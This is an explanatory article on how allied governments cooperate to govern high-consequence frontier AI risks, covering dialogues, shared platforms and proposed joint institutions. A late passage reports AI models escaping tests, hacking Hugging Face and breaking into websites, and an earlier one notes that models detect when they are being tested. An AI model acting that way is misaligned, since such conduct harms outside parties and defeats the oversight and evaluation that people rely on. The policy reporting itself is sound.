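# Allied Arrangements for Governing High-Consequence Frontier AI Risks

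## Frontier AI and the governments that try to govern it together

Allied arrangements for frontier AI are standing forms of cooperation among states that already work together on security or regard one another as trusted partners. Governments use them to try to contain the worst dangers of the most capable AI models and to share the benefits. Some arrangements consist of regular talks and joint statements. Others would give members a shared test facility or a joint body with its own staff and powers. So far governments have mostly held talks and signed declarations. They have also formed a network of national testing institutes, but none of these steps gave a joint body authority over an AI developer.

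### Frontier models and their risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer on a user's behalf, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. The frontier keeps advancing, so an agreement that names particular models quickly goes out of date.

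Developers build such a model in stages, starting by collecting and cleaning a vast body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, computers then adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until it predicts the data well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, developers reward the answers they want and penalise the rest. By 2025, much of the gain in ability came from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A government that watches only the largest pre-training runs would miss these gains.

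Before release, developers test what the model can do and how easily a determined user can get past its safeguards. Many follow a written "if-then" policy. For example, if tests suggest that a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company tightens security and restricts access. The level of ability that triggers these measures is called a capability threshold. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that a new model had reached such a threshold, and released it with extra safeguards. But Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release.

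Companies release models in two basic ways. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, which lets it cut off an abuser or correct a fault for everyone at once. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, change and run in private. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards with some retraining. Companies also use new models internally, where outsiders see very little.

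National borders do little to contain these risks. A criminal in one country can use a model from a second to attack a hospital in a third, and a pathogen can cross borders by air. Thieves who copied a closed model's weights could run it without its safeguards, although nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025. A developer abroad can also train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, to gain some of its abilities without stealing its weights. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, concludes that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

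American law could deal with a good part of the problem because the strongest developers are all in the United States. But it does not stop a laboratory elsewhere from publishing its model's weights, US officials do not see every attack on a Norwegian port or a Japanese bank, and the people abroad who would be harmed are not represented in Congress.

### Who holds what

The strongest public models come from US companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. US firms also dominate cloud computing and chip design, as The Straits Times reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Allies felt the effects of this position in June 2026, when President Trump, citing national security, told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. A week later, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access.

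Other allies hold parts of the AI supply chain that US companies cannot do without. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, and the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory used with them. Japanese firms supply much of the specialised material for chipmaking. The United Arab Emirates has offered a site for very large-scale computing, a planned five-gigawatt US-Emirati campus in Abu Dhabi (The National, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Britain, Canada and France employ many of the field's leading researchers.

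Allies are also customers for American AI. French President Emmanuel Macron appealed to this in June 2026, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, as Japan Today reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

These holdings give their owners unequal leverage. The US government can have a company close an online model to foreigners within days. Refusing to ship chip machinery hurts only once factories need new machines, but the refusing country loses export income immediately. Customers need a rival product good enough to switch to, and unnamed critics cited by Japan Today say Europe remains years behind its US rivals.

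China is the obvious source of rival products, at least for buyers who want to run a model themselves, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. These models trail the leading US models by some months. In late 2025 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year, and singled out the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their estimate rests on general benchmarks, which may not track dangerous skills closely, but it gives allied governments a rough timeline. When testers find a worrying ability in a closed American model, a downloadable model with a similar ability may be months away, and restrictions on the first model will not cover the second.

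### What a government AI institute does

Companies are the first to know what their models can do, so some governments have set up technical institutes to find out for themselves. The two that matter most here are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both took their current names in 2025.

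The staff of such an institute get access to a model, often before release, and test what it can do. They check, for example, whether it can find and exploit a software flaw, whether it can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and how long its safeguards withstand sustained attack. They report the problems they find to the developer, which can fix them, and to their own government, which can prepare for any that remain. They also work on better test methods, since the science is young. AISI is also part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific assessment led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

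AISI and CAISI began by measuring models that companies chose to hand over, without a regulator's power to order companies to do anything. *AI safety institutes form network* (Hemmadi, 2024) traces the practice to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where a small set of firms agreed to let authorities test their products. Relying on consent let testing start quickly, but a company could withhold that consent if it decides that a particular test comes at a bad time.

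An ally without a leading AI company can still contribute skill in testing AI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that, at the meeting that led to the Paris declaration of November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise and Japan's Sanae Takaichi pointed to her country's institute.

### Allies, treaty partners and trading partners

In strict diplomatic usage, allies are states that have promised to defend one another, as NATO members have. For AI, the word also needs to cover states that cooperate on security or see each other as trusted partners without such a promise. India and Singapore, for example, have no mutual-defence treaty with the United States, but both joined it in a November 2026 declaration on protecting AI supply chains, as VOA reported in *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

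A treaty partner is a state that has joined the same treaty, and rivals often join the same treaties. The United States, Russia and China, for example, all belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. China is also a major trading partner of nearly every US ally, but that trade does not lead any of them to share military secrets with China.

France is Canada's third-largest export market in the European Union (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). When Prime Minister Mark Carney visited Paris in June 2026, the two countries' leaders announced a General Security of Information Agreement. Agreements of this type set out how each government must guard the other's classified material. Friendly states can trade without one, as Canada and France did, but they would want one before sharing a secret finding about how an AI model can break into a power grid.

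### From Hiroshima to San Francisco

Governments reached the present position in nine steps:

- 2023: The G7 opened the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers, and G7 ministers have since reaffirmed its reporting framework, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness*.
- November 2023: At Bletchley Park in England, dozens of countries, China among them, pledged closer cooperation on AI safety.
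- May 2024: In Seoul, eleven governments agreed that their institutes would share information and research, and sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy models whose gravest risks they could not reduce.
- November 2024: Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, and its members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).
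- February 2025: In Paris, nearly sixty states signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.
- June 2026: At Evian in France, G7 leaders asked their finance and cybersecurity officials to look into frontier AI, in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026).
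- 21 September 2026: Twenty-two leaders asked UN member states, among others, to act on frontier AI, in a text available as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- 9 November 2026: Governments and AI companies signed the Paris declaration on common evaluation and incident reporting, with six governments on the first list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and nine on the list that Government.nl carried a day later.
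- 15 November 2026: The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting the supply chains behind what US officials now call "super intelligence".

The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit was a shared body of evidence. The governments there commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which is now in its second edition. Its advisory panel has members from more than thirty countries and international organisations, including China. The panel gives technical feedback and the report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps explain how such a mixed group has stayed together.

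The Seoul summit's effect on companies is easier to trace. Sixteen companies, including Beijing's Zhipu AI as well as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised to assess their frontier models and to say at what point a risk becomes intolerable. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for doing this. It is less clear whether companies follow their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues found few outside checks on compliance, and cited research which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. Canada and Britain went further than the group, agreeing in Seoul to exchange staff between their institutes and to give the Canadian institute access to British computing resources.

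Governments' common front on AI ended at the Paris summit in February 2025, when the United States and Britain did not sign the joint statement. The organisers had widened the subject to energy, jobs and public-interest AI, and only one of the statement's six numbered paragraphs dealt mainly with safety. The US government gave no immediate reason for not signing, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, though Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against "excessive regulation". Britain cited its national interest, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*.

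That explains little, and Britain's later conduct is a better guide. Britain signed the Paris declaration of November 2026, which dealt much more closely with testing and dangerous misuse, so it may have disliked the contents of the earlier statement more than the idea of signing one. A different prime minister was in office by then, which weakens the inference. The US government is on neither Paris list, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are on the second. Six days after the November declaration, it gathered its own group in San Francisco. Britain and Japan are the only governments on both that group's list and the November one.

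Governments that want more than another declaration will have to answer some practical questions:

- Should members just talk, share a facility, or create a body that can take decisions?
- Which dangers should they handle together, and which benefits should they share?
- Who may join, and must the United States lead?
- Who tests the models, and does a test in London count in Tokyo?
- When may people in one allied country use or examine a model from another?
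- Whom must a government warn when a model causes serious harm, or nearly does, and how do members keep dangerous findings secret?
- Why would a member keep its promises when breaking them pays?
- If members build AI together, who has how many votes?
- What should they offer to China, and to the many states outside the group, and what should they refuse?

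## Dialogue, shared platform and joint institution

Governments that announce cooperation on frontier AI may mean a yearly meeting, a common database or a new agency. The announcements sound alike because leaders always talk about trust and responsibility. Four practical tests distinguish these forms of cooperation.

### Four tests

- Staff: does anyone work for the arrangement itself, and not for one member's government?
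- Budget: does it have money to spend without going back to its members each time?
- Shared facility: do members use something in common, such as a test suite, a repository of results or a secure reporting channel?
- Delegated power: can it take a decision that counts for a member which did not agree to that decision?

A dialogue has no staff, budget or decision powers of its own. Ministries pay the officials they send, the host pays for the venue, and participants leave with a statement and some useful contacts. A shared platform has a facility but no authority over its members, and one member or an existing organisation usually lends the staff who run it. A joint institution has staff, a budget or decision powers of its own, given to it by its members. Any one of these is enough, so a secretariat of a dozen people who write reports counts as a joint institution, though a weak one.

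Suppose Canadian testers find a new American model gives a novice real help with a dangerous virus. If the countries have only a dialogue, the testers call their colleagues in London and Tokyo, who may or may not take the matter up. If the three countries share a platform, the testers enter the result in a common repository, and the British and Japanese institutes can run the same test that week, but each government still decides alone whether to press the company. Governments find the third option, a joint institution with delegated power, the hardest to accept. It could require the company to open its safeguards to inspection even if the US government would rather wait.

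An institution is different from a treaty, though the two are easily confused. The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding on its members but has never had an inspectorate. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, has a staff and reviews its members' conduct without a treaty, though its standards have no legal force until national regulators adopt them. A US president could therefore join an institution even if the Senate would not approve a treaty.

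Another common mistake is to count a promise as the thing promised. The verbs governments use help readers avoid this. Governments that "commit" to something accept that they will do it. If they "ask" their officials to do it, they have assigned a task, and if they "encourage" it, they have left the choice to somebody else. If they agree to "explore" an idea, they have promised only to think about it.

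### Talks at Evian and in the G20

The G7 leaders gave frontier AI one paragraph in their growth statement of 17 June 2026, a long text mostly about energy, trade and global imbalances. They asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including its effects on productivity and jobs, with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. They asked the G7's cyber expert group, which brings together officials who protect the financial system from attack, to improve information sharing and identify good practice "as appropriate". They only encouraged "further dialogue" between the national cybersecurity agencies and other G7 groups.

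That is a dialogue by all four tests. The leaders mostly gave people who already meet another subject to discuss. They created no post or fund and set no date for a report.

In the same statement, the G7 goes much further on other subjects than on AI. On quantum technology, the leaders could point to a central banks' working group that had already written a report. On oil, they urged importing countries to build up reserves in line with the International Energy Agency's requirement that its members hold emergency stocks worth at least 90 days of net imports. Nothing in the AI paragraph is as specific as that requirement. Oil-importing states founded the agency in 1974 after an embargo, and it has its own staff and budget.

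More may have happened at the meeting than the growth statement records. Chief executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with the leaders on the last day, along with the heads of leading AI companies from every G7 country and one from India. According to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026), it was the first session of its kind. Reports of a US-led "trusted partner" programme followed. Bitter also writes that the leaders agreed on sharing data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models. The growth statement does not contain that wording, so Bitter's account is weaker evidence of what the seven governments have bound themselves to do.

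Counting pledges also reveals little. Digital matters made up 47% of all the commitments in the leaders' declarations at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, and a smaller share at Evian, though Bitter, of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, judges the Evian ones weightier. The group also grades members on whether they keep selected commitments, giving +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. A government could earn full marks on a pledge to encourage dialogue by arranging a call between two agencies. A member could therefore score highly without making the public any safer.

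Britain wants the next round of talks to take place in the G20, which it chairs in 2027. The group consists of 19 large economies, including China and Russia, plus the European Union and the African Union, so an agreement there would reach well beyond the allies. AI was a late addition to the British plan. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, confirmed in November 2025 that Britain would host the summit. The UK government's announcement, *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*, covered growth, trade and investment but did not mention AI. His successor, Andy Burnham, put AI at the centre of the presidency in a speech at the United Nations in September 2026.

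On 30 November 2026 Burnham gave the plan a name, telling a committee of MPs that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. It would rest on four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- Humans can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about what they know of the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
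- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish proposed international standards "for discussion" before the G20 meets in Miami. Leaders would then agree the compact in Manchester, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates as 27–28 November 2027.

The guardrails mean little without the standards, because hardly any government would say it opposes human control. Two governments could agree to independent checks while one lets the developer choose the checker and withhold the model's weights from it. If AISI's draft specifies what access a checker must have, governments will have a specific requirement to disagree about.

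Burnham also has a dialogue in mind. He told the UN that in the 2008 financial crisis, small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into effect at home (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026). Under that model, countries keep control of their own decisions. The nearest thing to a shared facility is his offer to open AISI's expertise to other countries, but AISI would remain a British body under British ministers.

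### Platforms: the Hiroshima reports and the Paris declaration

The G7's Hiroshima process has gone a step beyond dialogue. In its 2023 code of conduct, the G7 asks developers to look for risks before and after release, protect their models from theft and tell the public what the models can and cannot do. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they follow the code, using a framework run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies. Companies answer standard questions about risk management, testing and security, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, in 2025.

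Members therefore share a facility, with staff provided by the OECD. An official in Ottawa can compare two companies' answers and see that only one describes outside testing. But filing is voluntary, so a careless developer can stay out. Companies that do file describe their own conduct, and no inspector visits to check whether the descriptions are true.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, had wanted the G7 to do much more. In 2023, its *Establishing U.S. Global Leadership in the Era of GenAI* recommended a new G7 forum under the Hiroshima process. Members would write common rules for uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and a group of experts would determine violations and their consequences. SCSP also wanted members to explore a way to monitor and verify what AI companies do. The G7 created the questionnaire but did not set up a group of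 experts to judge the answers.

In Paris on 9 November 2026, governments and companies promised a second platform. They made three commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. In the full text on Government.nl, the promises within each commitment vary considerably in strength.

Governments, researchers and developers "are committed to establishing" a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They singled out cyber attack, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also "agree to publish" their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The repository "could" hold test tools, risk assessments and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They look to existing networks for the technical work, such as NAAIMES, which Britain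 coordinates, according to DSIT, the British technology ministry.

Developers made the firmest promises, which concern responsibility. They "commit to disclose" their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in a way to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Their commitment to outside testing is weaker. They will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which lets a company carry on much as before. They only "acknowledge" the danger that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

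The signatories also "commit to ensure strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards. The commitment is strongly worded, but it applies to standards that each country's own authorities set or recognise. In a country without such standards, a developer can comply without changing anything.

On information sharing, governments "commit to offer" confidential channels for whistleblowers, but the signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify and report serious incidents.

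Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the Paris text too weak, and notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, since the text names no level of danger at which a developer must stop and no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's account. Still, some of the promises are specific enough for outsiders to check. By the end of 2027, anyone will be able to see whether the public repository exists and contains more than press releases. Signatories will also find it awkward to tell an evaluator that they cannot shut down a model in training.

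Companies and governments signed the same document in Paris, which is in itself a modest advance on Seoul in 2024, where they signed separate ones. The Paris meeting grew out of the contacts between leaders and executives at Evian, according to the French presidency's communiqué in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

Official lists of the governments that signed differ. The Canadian prime minister's office named six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) reported early on 10 November that the office also named ten companies and four civil society groups, and said it would update the list. Later that morning the Dutch government published a list that also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

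The three states that appear only on the Dutch list may have signed overnight, or a Dutch official may have copied the attendance list, since the nine states listed are exactly the nine whose leaders took part in the meeting. An update would be unlikely to drop a name, yet the Dutch page omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo company on the Canadian list. The six signatures on both lists are secure. The only evidence that Britain and Japan signed is the Dutch page, so any conclusion about British policy that assumes Britain signed also depends on that page.

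US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, although his government did not sign. Stanciuc notes that Google and Meta are also missing. A common evaluation framework would leave out Google, one of the three strongest developers, unless the company cooperates in some other way.

### Institutions on paper

The boldest official proposal for a new body is in the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026, before the Paris meeting. The leaders who signed it want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models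 cross capability thresholds.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency employs inspectors who visit nuclear sites to check what governments have declared, so it passes all four tests. The September text, by contrast, creates no agency or binding rule and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders call on companies to build "mandatory" testing into their own protocols, but testing would be legally required only once a legislature passed a law.

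Twenty countries and the European Commission backed the call at launch, according to the Finnish president's launch-day list. The list has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported more than 20 countries. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. The call remains open to new endorsements.

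Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the leaders have misidentified the problem, because governments are losing control of the companies rather than the technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already act by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer intrusion. He is surely right about speed, and a fine in the billions would worry a chief executive more than a declaration does. But his remedy works best on companies with offices and customers in Europe or America, and elsewhere it has the same gaps as American law alone. Governments can also enforce existing laws while they negotiate a worldwide agreement.

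Seven weeks later, in November, the Paris signatories were more cautious about new bodies. The leaders in September had wanted to explore creating an institution, but the Paris signatories recognised only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and what its scope might be. The Paris passage concerns incident reporting, while the September one also covers standards and verification. Still, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts, and the one they signed in September was bolder. The involvement of companies may explain part of the change, because OpenAI and Microsoft also signed the Paris text and had to find its wording acceptable.

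Governments that wanted to build an institution would have to decide who belongs, who votes and who pays. SCSP tries to answer those questions in *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*. The proposed forum would have three aims: to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing generative AI, to limit serious harm to society such as discrimination, and to settle disputes when one state's use of AI intrudes on another, for instance through influence operations. SCSP reserves the gravest dangers, including loss of control, for a separate forum of national leaders.

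FAIRR would have no treaty, because SCSP judged that treaties are too hard to ratify and that distrust of international institutions is too deep. Regulators, companies, academics and civil society would draft standards in the forum, and each country's regulators would apply them at home. The founding members would come from the G20. Any other state that is home to a company above a set threshold of computing power would also join, and SCSP gives the United Arab Emirates as an example. SCSP wanted China to be a member, partly to keep it from gathering other states around rival rules. FAIRR is therefore broader than an allied arrangement, though an American think tank designed it with US interests in mind.

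Companies above the threshold would vote too. To keep governments in charge, states would together hold twice as many votes as the companies. The number of votes each state gets would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosts, with a minimum of one.

The formula's guaranteed minimum can conflict with its proportional split. Suppose that 12 companies qualify, with one vote each, and that eight of them are American. The states then share 24 votes, and a proportional split would give the United States 16. But the G20 has 21 members, and the United Arab Emirates would make 22. If each gets its guaranteed vote, only two votes remain to reflect the companies, and the United States can have at most three. The designers would have to give each company several votes or drop the minimum. Depending on which they chose, the United States would either dominate the states' side or have barely more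 votes than Argentina.

To enforce standards, regulators would review one another's work, as they do in the Financial Stability Board. SCSP expects investors to avoid countries that do badly in these reviews. Governments would pay most of the cost of a secretariat in proportion to their votes, and companies would pay the rest according to their market value. FAIRR would have staff and a budget but little power over its members. They could outvote a state on a standard and criticise it for ignoring the result, but they could not make it comply.

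| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Staff and budget | Shared facility | Delegated power | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evian tasks on AI | Agreed by G7 governments | None | None | None | Dialogue |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by the UK government | None; AISI offers help | None | None | Dialogue |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | In use since 2025 | Lent by the OECD | Published company reports | None | Shared platform |
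| Paris repository | Promised by governments and companies | None named | Public store of test findings | None | Shared platform, not yet built |
| Institution in the September call | Proposed by governments, to "explore" | Not specified | Not specified | Might set standards and enable verification | Joint institution, not yet designed |
| FAIRR | Proposed by a think tank | Secretariat, paid for by members | None specified | Votes on standards, peer review | Joint institution, not adopted |

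### Do talks grow into institutions?

Diplomats often defend a weak declaration as a first step. The argument behind this defence has four premises:

1. Governments that meet regularly come to use the same terms and to know whom to call.
2. Once they share terms, they can build common tools cheaply.
3. Using the tools brings up problems that the tools cannot settle, such as two institutes that get different results from the same model.
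4. Governments then give a joint body the staff, money and power to settle them.

The record supports the claim about shared terms. The Paris signatories named the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting and the September call as groundwork for their text, and five of the six governments known to have signed it had also signed the September call. But the United States signed neither text, so the habit of cooperation is growing fastest among governments that do not regulate the strongest developers.

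Common tools have also followed talks. The Hiroshima process went from a code of conduct to a reporting framework in less than two years, and the institutes that governments set up around the Bletchley summit formed a network a year later. The link from talks to common tools is the best supported in the argument, probably because adopting a shared tool requires so little of governments. It does not let foreigners overrule a government, which ministers would have to justify to parliament.

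It is too early to say whether the tools will create a demand for something stronger. The Paris repository does not exist yet, so institutes cannot yet disagree about its contents. Even if they later do, governments might accept the disagreement. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, argued for closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reports.

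The last premise is the weak one. Governments have already tried a small joint institution for AI, the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of a proposal by Canada and France during Canada's 2018 G7 presidency. It opened in 2020 with fifteen members, a secretariat at the OECD and expert centres in Montréal and Paris. It had people and money but no authority over any member or developer. In 2024 its members merged it into the OECD's own AI work rather than strengthening it.

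Finance offers a more encouraging case. In 1999 the G7's finance ministers and central bankers set up the Financial Stability Forum, a modest group for discussing weaknesses in the banking system. It stayed modest for ten years, until the banks crashed. In April 2009 the G20 leaders met in London, enlarged the forum, gave it a stronger mandate and renamed it the Financial Stability Board. At the same summit they pledged more than $1 trillion to steady the world economy, according to the UK government. The earlier talks gave the leaders something to build on, but it took a crash for them to strengthen the forum, and the board still cannot order its members to do anything.

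So the argument holds in a weaker form, in which talks prepare for an institution that a shock then creates. This is less comforting for AI than for banking, because governments could repair much of the damage from the 2008 financial crisis with money, but could not do the same after an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an AI system. If they wait for a disaster to persuade them, they will create the institution too late to prevent that disaster. A smaller shock might be enough. Burnham set out his compact just after a cyber attack on Britain's welfare ministry that he believes AI tools made possible.

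Talks can also replace action, which is AlgorithmWatch's main complaint. A leader who has just signed a declaration can tell voters that the problem is being dealt with. The G20 meeting in Miami will give an early sign of whether the British plan is moving beyond dialogue. It will have done so slightly if governments there assign a named group to finish AISI's draft standards by a fixed date. If they only welcome the draft, Burnham will have less than a year before Manchester to get a firmer commitment.

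## Which risks and which benefits are covered

Allied governments have to decide which AI risks to handle together, whatever form their cooperation takes. AI can help a student cheat in an exam and might help a terrorist make a virus. A joint body that took on both would spend most of its time on cheating, because it happens every day.

### High-consequence and "high-risk"

A high-consequence risk is a risk of very large or irreversible harm. Members would judge severity by how many people could die or how much essential infrastructure could fail, and reversibility by whether anyone could repair the damage. Whether allies need to act jointly depends on how easily the harm crosses borders and how fast it unfolds. If harm builds slowly within one country, that country's courts and regulators can usually handle it.

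An engineered pathogen meets every part of the definition, but a hiring program that scores women lower does not, because the employer can withdraw it and a court can award compensation. Election interference is harder to classify. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, an AI-generated recording spread in which a pro-European candidate appeared to discuss electoral fraud. He lost, though *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) notes that people still debate whether the recording decided the result. Voters cannot easily reverse an election, but a forger does not need a frontier model to fake a voice, so an arrangement for frontier models would do little to stop such recordings.

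The EU's AI Act applies the label "high-risk" to particular uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and marking exams. The same model can therefore be high-risk when an employer uses it to rank candidates but not when that employer uses it to draft a newsletter. The Act covers the most powerful models separately, as general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead uses "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs.

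The official texts of 2026 do not cover the same dangers:

| Text | Cyber attack | Biological or chemical weapons | Loss of control | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evian paragraph on AI (June) | Yes, in finance | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| September call | Yes, as break-ins by AI systems | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Paris declaration (November) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not singled out |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

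Cyber attack is the only risk on every list. The G7's finance officials could therefore do everything the leaders asked of them on AI at Evian without discussing biological risks.

### How strong the evidence is

Bengio and colleagues also cover scams, unreliable answers and the weakening of critical thinking. Most of these are everyday harms that national authorities can handle. Biological attack, cyber attack and loss of control are the ones that clearly fit the definition of high-consequence risk.

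Bengio and colleagues found that models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to biological weapons, but could not say how much the difficulty of getting materials still limits attackers. The evidence on cyber attack is firmer. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, though it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

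They call the evidence robust for software vulnerabilities and AI-generated media. For dangers that depend on future abilities, the evidence has to come from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. They say this puts governments in an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench useless rules and waiting for proof may leave the public exposed.

Governments and international bodies nominate the report's advisory panel. Outside specialists read early drafts, and the panel then comments on a consolidated draft, as do senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The writers consider the comments but have full discretion over what to print, so a government can object to a finding about AI but cannot remove it. Bengio, as chair, takes final responsibility. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

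The United States is not on the published list of countries that nominated panel members, although American researchers helped write the report and American companies reviewed it. So an ally that cites the report in Washington is citing evidence that no US nominee has examined for the panel.

The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and the evidence on control has changed since. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's models escaped a test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Google and Meta have also reported that models took unforeseen or forbidden actions in testing. Some models reached the internet and broke into websites, though without major consequences so far, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026). By November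 the California governor's office was referring to dozens of escapes (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

These episodes fall short of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear way to regain control. But they show that a model can leave a test and act on other people's computers, which Bengio and colleagues could treat only as a possibility. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Allied governments that copied that threshold could miss similar warnings.

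### How a capability threshold would work

Crossing a capability threshold triggers a company's safeguards under its own policy, but under an allied arrangement it would trigger duties or consultations that the members had agreed on. In the September call, which the President of the Republic of Finland published, leaders suggested that states meet when a threshold is crossed, but did not settle what to measure or who would declare the crossing.

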